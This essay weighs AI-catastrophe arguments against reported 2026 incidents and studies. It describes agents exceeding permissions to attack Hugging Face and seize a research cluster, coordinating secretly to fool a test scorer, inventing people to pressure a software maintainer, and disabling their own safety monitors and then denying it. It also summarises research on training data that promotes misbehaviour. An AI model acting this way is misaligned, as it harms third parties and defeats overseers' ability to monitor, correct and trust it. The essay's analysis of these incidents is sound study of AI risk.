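Silva also found little research on catastrophe. Only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risks, or controlling AI systems that resist. Nearly three quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. The figure of 28 is too low as a measure of company interest, because companies often report tests for dangerous capabilities in documents that accompany a new model. A researcher may also study interpretability out of fear of extinction without saying so in the abstract. Still, most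 published safety research concerns existing systems, and much of it would be useful even if superintelligence never came.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers have little contact. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found that more than 80% of collaborations stay within one field. This separation may explain some of the gaps better than hostility does. A researcher who never works with anyone who studies discrimination is less likely to notice that a safety filter treats a dialect as offensive.

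### Whether warnings fed the race

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the people he calls doomers wanted to slow AI down but accelerated it instead. He says that by announcing that language models would soon lead to AGI, they gave AI companies free publicity, which helped make those companies very rich. In his view, they also helped persuade the White House that the nation's survival depended on the technology.

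Marcus's main example is a dispute between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon. According to Marcus, Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Hegseth rejected these limits and signed a contract with Altman that Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes. Marcus suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive partly because he had heard that language models would change the world.

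Marcus wants much more work on AI safety and says that even ten or twenty years would not be a lot of time, but he objects to the claim that AGI is imminent. Later events have weakened some of his evidence. In the summer of 2025 he wrote that he was "hard-pressed to find any domain in which LLMs truly act autonomously". A year later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face that nobody had asked for. But the own-goal argument doesn't depend on the forecasts being false, because an accurate warning that a machine will soon bring enormous power can also make people want to own it.

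The rival explanation is that products drove the race. Swoboda and colleagues attributed the rise in investment to ChatGPT, and both sides of the dispute over human feedback also assumed that ChatGPT attracted investment. Investors could see that people wanted the product without having any opinion about extinction. Hegseth's behaviour has a similar explanation, since a military that wants surveillance and drones wants tools it can use now, and Anthropic's models were already good at many tasks.

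Like Alexander, Big Technology argues that the warnings now hurt the companies. Politicians have used them to call for hearings and for pauses in building data centres, just when the companies need to grow quickly to justify their valuations. But Marcus is mostly talking about earlier years, when the warnings may have impressed investors more than they frightened voters.

Marcus describes a plausible sequence of events but doesn't measure how much the warnings added. A researcher could compare investment after prominent warnings with investment after major product releases, though warnings and releases often come close together. For example, Jacob Coxon's resignation and the release of Astra both happened in September 2026.

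The founding of OpenAI is better evidence that fear of AI has backfired. After attending an early AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, Musk agreed to give $10 million to the cause. By the end of 2015, he and other donors had together promised OpenAI $1 billion. In his case, fear of AI led fairly directly to money for building it. That link is much harder to show for the investors who came after ChatGPT.

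### Training on stories about dangerous AI

Existential-risk writing could also affect AI systems without persuading anyone. Language models learn partly from text that describes machines deceiving people and seizing power. A model that learns from this text how AIs typically behave may behave that way itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, which makes them very small by current standards. Each read about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The models differed in what they read about AI:

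- One read ordinary text, mostly from the web.
- One read the same kind of text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI and of menacing non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000.
- One read ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems that misbehave, which made up about 1% of the total.
- One read ordinary text plus a similar amount about AI systems that behave well when the stakes are high.

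Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad choice. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Another AI model had written the scenarios from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The invented documents covered situations from the articles but not the textbooks, so the textbook scenarios tested whether any effect spread to new situations.

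| What the model read | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI from the training text made the models choose badly less often, so what people write about AI does seem to affect how models behave. But the filter flagged over 9% of the text, including science fiction and general discussion of AI, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from people who warn about extinction.

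Adding documents about misbehaving AI tests more directly whether such documents make models misbehave, and the effect was small. Bad choices rose from 45% to 51% on the article questions and did not change on the textbook questions. A model that picked answers at random would make the bad choice 50% of the time, so the rise may partly reflect less consistent answers. The amount of extra text was also large, with nearly 2,800 documents on average for each article question.

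Companies train models further to be helpful and safe before selling them, and Tice and colleagues gave all four models this kind of training. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one initially trained on only ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the one whose initial training included text about well-behaved AI. The model given extra stories of misbehaviour ended up doing better than the one given only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But some of their models stayed worse after further training when the stories of misbehaviour came only near the end of the initial training.

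The questions were simple, and a model that answers them correctly may still act badly when it has tools and a long task. Tice and colleagues could not afford to train several copies of each model, so they don't know how much the results vary by chance. They also left out the more intensive reinforcement learning that leading companies now use. The experiment shows that this kind of influence is possible, but not that it affects products such as Claude or ChatGPT.

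If the effect turns out to matter in larger models, asking people to stop writing about dangerous AI would be a poor remedy. Adding documents about good behaviour worked much better than removing the discussion, and it lowered average scores on tests of general ability by only two to four percentage points. Many of those documents describe an AI that considers doing something harmful and decides against it. Their writers must first work out how an AI might be tempted to deceive people or resist being switched off.

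## Have the events of 2026 made the scenarios less hypothetical?

Nordmann objected to reasoning from a future that nobody has observed, and his objection gets weaker as people observe parts of the scenario, as they did with some parts in 2026. That year, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into computers that nobody had told them to touch, and AI took over a growing share of the research that produces new AI. The later steps of Good and Bostrom's argument are still hypothetical.

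| Step in the scenario | What people had observed by late 2026 | What nobody had observed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents act without permission | Dozens of cases at several companies, mostly in training or tests | Serious harm to the public |
| Agents pursue means nobody asked for | Agents collected passwords and access to computers in order to pass a test | An agent with a lasting goal of its own |
| AI speeds up AI research | Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research work | A speed-up that would continue without more staff or chips |
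| Superintelligence | Systems that outperform most people at some difficult tasks | A system far better than people at nearly everything |
| Irreversible loss of control | A company lost control of some agents for days | A loss of control that people could not reverse |

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began running a test called ExploitGym on several of its models. In each task, an agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. It intended to keep them apart from one another and off the internet, but within days hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face.

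OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two were from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had turned a shared internal service into a message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined the attack.

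Many of these agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within about four hours, agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without attacking the software. But they had read the research paper describing the test and expected an automatic scorer to check how they obtained the flag, so they spent the next few days trying to fool the scorer.

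The first reports, including Fortune (2026) in July, said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to find answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed.

One agent coordinated much of the work and gave out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents that expected to fail ended their own runs to gather information for the others. A few refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's computers, but went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Platformer reports that the investigators' search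 found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered telling a person.

The agents obtained some private data and passwords from Hugging Face. They then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start shutting them down. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, so they didn't cover the message boards that agents had used since May or the later break-in at OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important without telling readers. They had to use AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their counts are easier to trust than their explanation of why the agents they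 were investigating acted as they did, which they inferred from the reasoning those agents wrote down as they worked.

Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence fits much of this. The agents had a dull goal, passing a test, and they pursued it by acquiring passwords, computers and information that nobody had offered them. But Bostrom also expected a system to protect its own existence, and some of these agents gave up their runs. An agent that thinks it has already failed loses nothing by stopping, but its own goal gives it no reason to help the others. OpenAI's explanation is that agents adopted goals from one another. Bostrom's argument doesn't predict this, because it is about a single system with one fixed goal.

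### The other incidents

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in its own tests two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. About one in five of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included at least one such action. However, the 19 actions were not independent, because most were part of one long effort by a single agent.

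That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and invented several people to pressure the volunteer whose approval it needed. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so they had not escaped from anything. It had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking and never told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. AISI says the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes acted the same way with correct instructions. It cannot yet tell how far the agents treated the exercise as fiction. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs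 Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

More cases came out in the autumn. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had listed 19 of its own incidents on a public page by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI often found them months later. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had refused it access. In another, a model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) describes an agent that knew it was not allowed to use the web, found a way to use it anyway, and kept improving its method after finishing the task.

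NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports two cases that OpenAI disclosed on 20 October, both from internal coding jobs rather than tests. One agent, which had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off safety alerts meant for the security team. The other removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI doesn't know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or have a tendency to avoid monitoring.

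### Early instances or familiar failures

People who take the scenarios seriously see these incidents as early examples of what they predicted. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot". The Breakthrough Journal essay describes the incidents as familiar security failures in badly contained software. According to the essay, the models learned to cheat because training rewarded cheating that nobody noticed. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and huge computing budgets, put them in a poorly secured environment, and turned off the safeguards it uses in its products.

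OpenAI's own findings support much of that account. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who dealt with the July outage it caused didn't know what it meant.

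But people worried about extinction would give the same explanation. They have long warned about imperfect rewards, like the one that kept the racing-game agent from finishing its race. Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks the July attack happened because scoring programs had rewarded earlier cheating. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that helped produce the main model. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports OpenAI's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security had.

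So the two readings mostly agree about what happened. They disagree about whether ordinary precautions will keep working as agents become more capable.

The Breakthrough Journal essay also calls the concept of misalignment incoherent, because people describe a model as misaligned both when it obeys an order to make a bioweapon and when it disobeys an order not to hack a website. People do use the word in both ways, which makes it imprecise. But classifying the July attack doesn't require a theory of human values, because neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face wanted it.

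The essay makes a more important claim, that every high-profile incident came from contexts designed to test a model's limits. This was roughly true of the summer's best-known cases, although OpenAI's agents had first built message boards during training. The two coding jobs in October don't fit the claim. They also weaken the case for relying on monitoring, because the agent disabled it in both. The essay's narrower claim, that nobody has clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial products with reasonable safeguards, still holds.

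It is also right that extinction is too high a bar for concern. The essay discusses a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people. The 2026 incidents were very far from either outcome and from the $1 trillion of damage in Carlsmith's fourth step.

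How much the incidents should change someone's estimate depends on what that person expected, and people who thought such incidents belonged to science fiction have the most reason to change their minds. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone gave a 10% chance to the view that people will lose control of advanced AI. They thought an attack like July's was 90% likely by now if that view is right, and still 60% likely if it is wrong, because companies are careless. The attack then multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the estimate from 10% to about 14%. A critic who also started at 10%, but thought an attack only 10% likely if the view is wrong because software doesn't do such things, has to multiply the odds by nine and ends up at 50%.

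### How much AI research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" is level 4 on a scale of automation from 0 to 5. At that level, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

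A sixfold or hundredfold rise in this share could speed up research by much less than six or a hundred times. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would take 74% as long, making it about 35% faster. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that companies have no standard method for measuring this share, and that the measurement may rely on AI to judge work done by AI.

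Good assumed that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that it might not. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding staff and computing power, and call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic model, better algorithms affect further progress in two ways:

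- directly, because earlier discoveries make the next ones easier or, more often, harder to find;
- through AI, because better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to improve the algorithms.

Let *a* be the direct effect, *b* the effect of better algorithms on AI capability, and *c* the effect of AI capability on the amount of progress researchers make each year. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself only if

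*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

If *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8, then *a* + *bc* is 0.7. Algorithms that are 1% better then lead to only 0.7% more progress a year, so the growth rate falls. If AI became twice as useful for research, *c* would be 1.6 and the total would be 1.1, enough for the growth rate to rise. A shortage of chips for experiments, or of people who are good at judging which ideas to try, could lower *c* again.

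To apply this to real data, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. They estimate that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. The actual gain has been around 9% since companies began using coding agents. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration isn't happening now, but that the feedback is getting stronger and could reach the threshold soon.

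They describe their 9% as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It relies on how much AI companies say the tools help their engineers, and people are bad at judging this. The true figure could be well below 9%, or already close to 15%. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) made the same complaint about staff surveys that Anthropic had used as evidence. METR added that research could speed up substantially before anyone fully automates it, so the absence of full automation is not very reassuring.

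Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not produce superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making training more efficient, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A system could become extremely good at improving algorithms while its other abilities improved much more slowly. The July agents give some idea of how uneven abilities are at present. They found flaws in software that its makers had not known about, but also got in one another's way and spent days trying to beat a check that didn't exist.

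### A verdict from 2025, one year later

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November, El Louadi (2025) argued that sixty years after Good, nobody had observed any of the three things the extinction scenario needs: sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that people can't fix. The paper is a useful record of what a critic could say just before 2026.

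The claim about self-improvement still holds, since people supervise the work that Claude leads and companies still have to buy more chips to make progress. But one of El Louadi's supporting arguments was already weak. He noted that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose nearly fivefold. The best models were already close to the maximum score, so their gains had to shrink. Progress was fast elsewhere. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* mentions a test in which AI systems have to reproduce the results of published research. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later.

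El Louadi's claim about strategic awareness is much harder to defend now. He never says exactly what would count, but agents that worked out how they would be graded, divided the work among hundreds of others and tried to alter the record of what they had done were behaving strategically in any ordinary sense of the word. He also argued that models flatter their users and that this deference is the opposite of the cold pursuit of resources Bostrom predicted, but the same kind of model can evidently do both.

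He is still right about lethal misalignment. No incident is known to have killed anyone, and the hundredfold drop OpenAI measured suggests that people can do a lot about the problem. His claim that rates of catastrophic failure fall by orders of magnitude every year is harder to reconcile with The Decoder's report that METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies over the summer.

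El Louadi thought that sixty years without these phenomena should make people more sceptical. Most of those years are very weak evidence, because nobody in 1975 or 2005 had an agent that could have attacked another company's computers. If he treats the absence of such behaviour as evidence against the scenarios, he also has to treat its appearance as evidence for them.

### What future evidence would show

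Either reading can explain almost any single event after it happens. Investigators will find a security flaw behind every break-in, and someone who fears superintelligence can say that a quiet year only means agents have learned to hide. Predictions are therefore more useful if people write them down beforehand.

| What to watch | Would favour familiar security failures | Would favour early instances of the scenarios |
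|---|---|---|
| Incidents after companies fix their tests and security | They become rarer even as agents become more capable | They continue, and agents find ways round the fixes |
| Where they happen | Almost only in tests with the safeguards off | In ordinary products with the safeguards on |
| Whom agents deceive | Automatic scorers, to get a better grade | The people supervising them, to avoid correction |
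| What happens when a task ends | The behaviour stops | Agents keep the access they gained, or resist being shut down |
| How much each gain in AI capability helps research | Stays below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration | Rises above it and stays there |

There is already some evidence on the third row, and it is mixed. Greenblatt (2026), in his summary of the investigation, says that the July agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, even though they did so much work to fool the scorer. But an agent lied to a programmer in October, and agents in AISI's test invented people.

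To settle the first row, researchers need a rate measured with the same monitor each time, not a count of disclosures. OpenAI's list grew in October because the company had looked harder at what happened in June, so a careful company can appear to have more problems than a careless one. Anthropic has published something close to such a rate. Its monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions its agents made in August, or at least 21,000. Most of those may have been harmless, but the same figure for later and more capable models would show whether the problem is growing.

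People cannot wait to observe the last step, an irreversible loss of control, because they could not recover from it. But they can measure how long it takes to regain control in smaller cases. In July, 11 days passed between the agents rebuilding their message board and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. An agent had posted the first message in May, more than two months before the alert. If that delay shrinks while agents become faster and more capable, ordinary security is keeping up.
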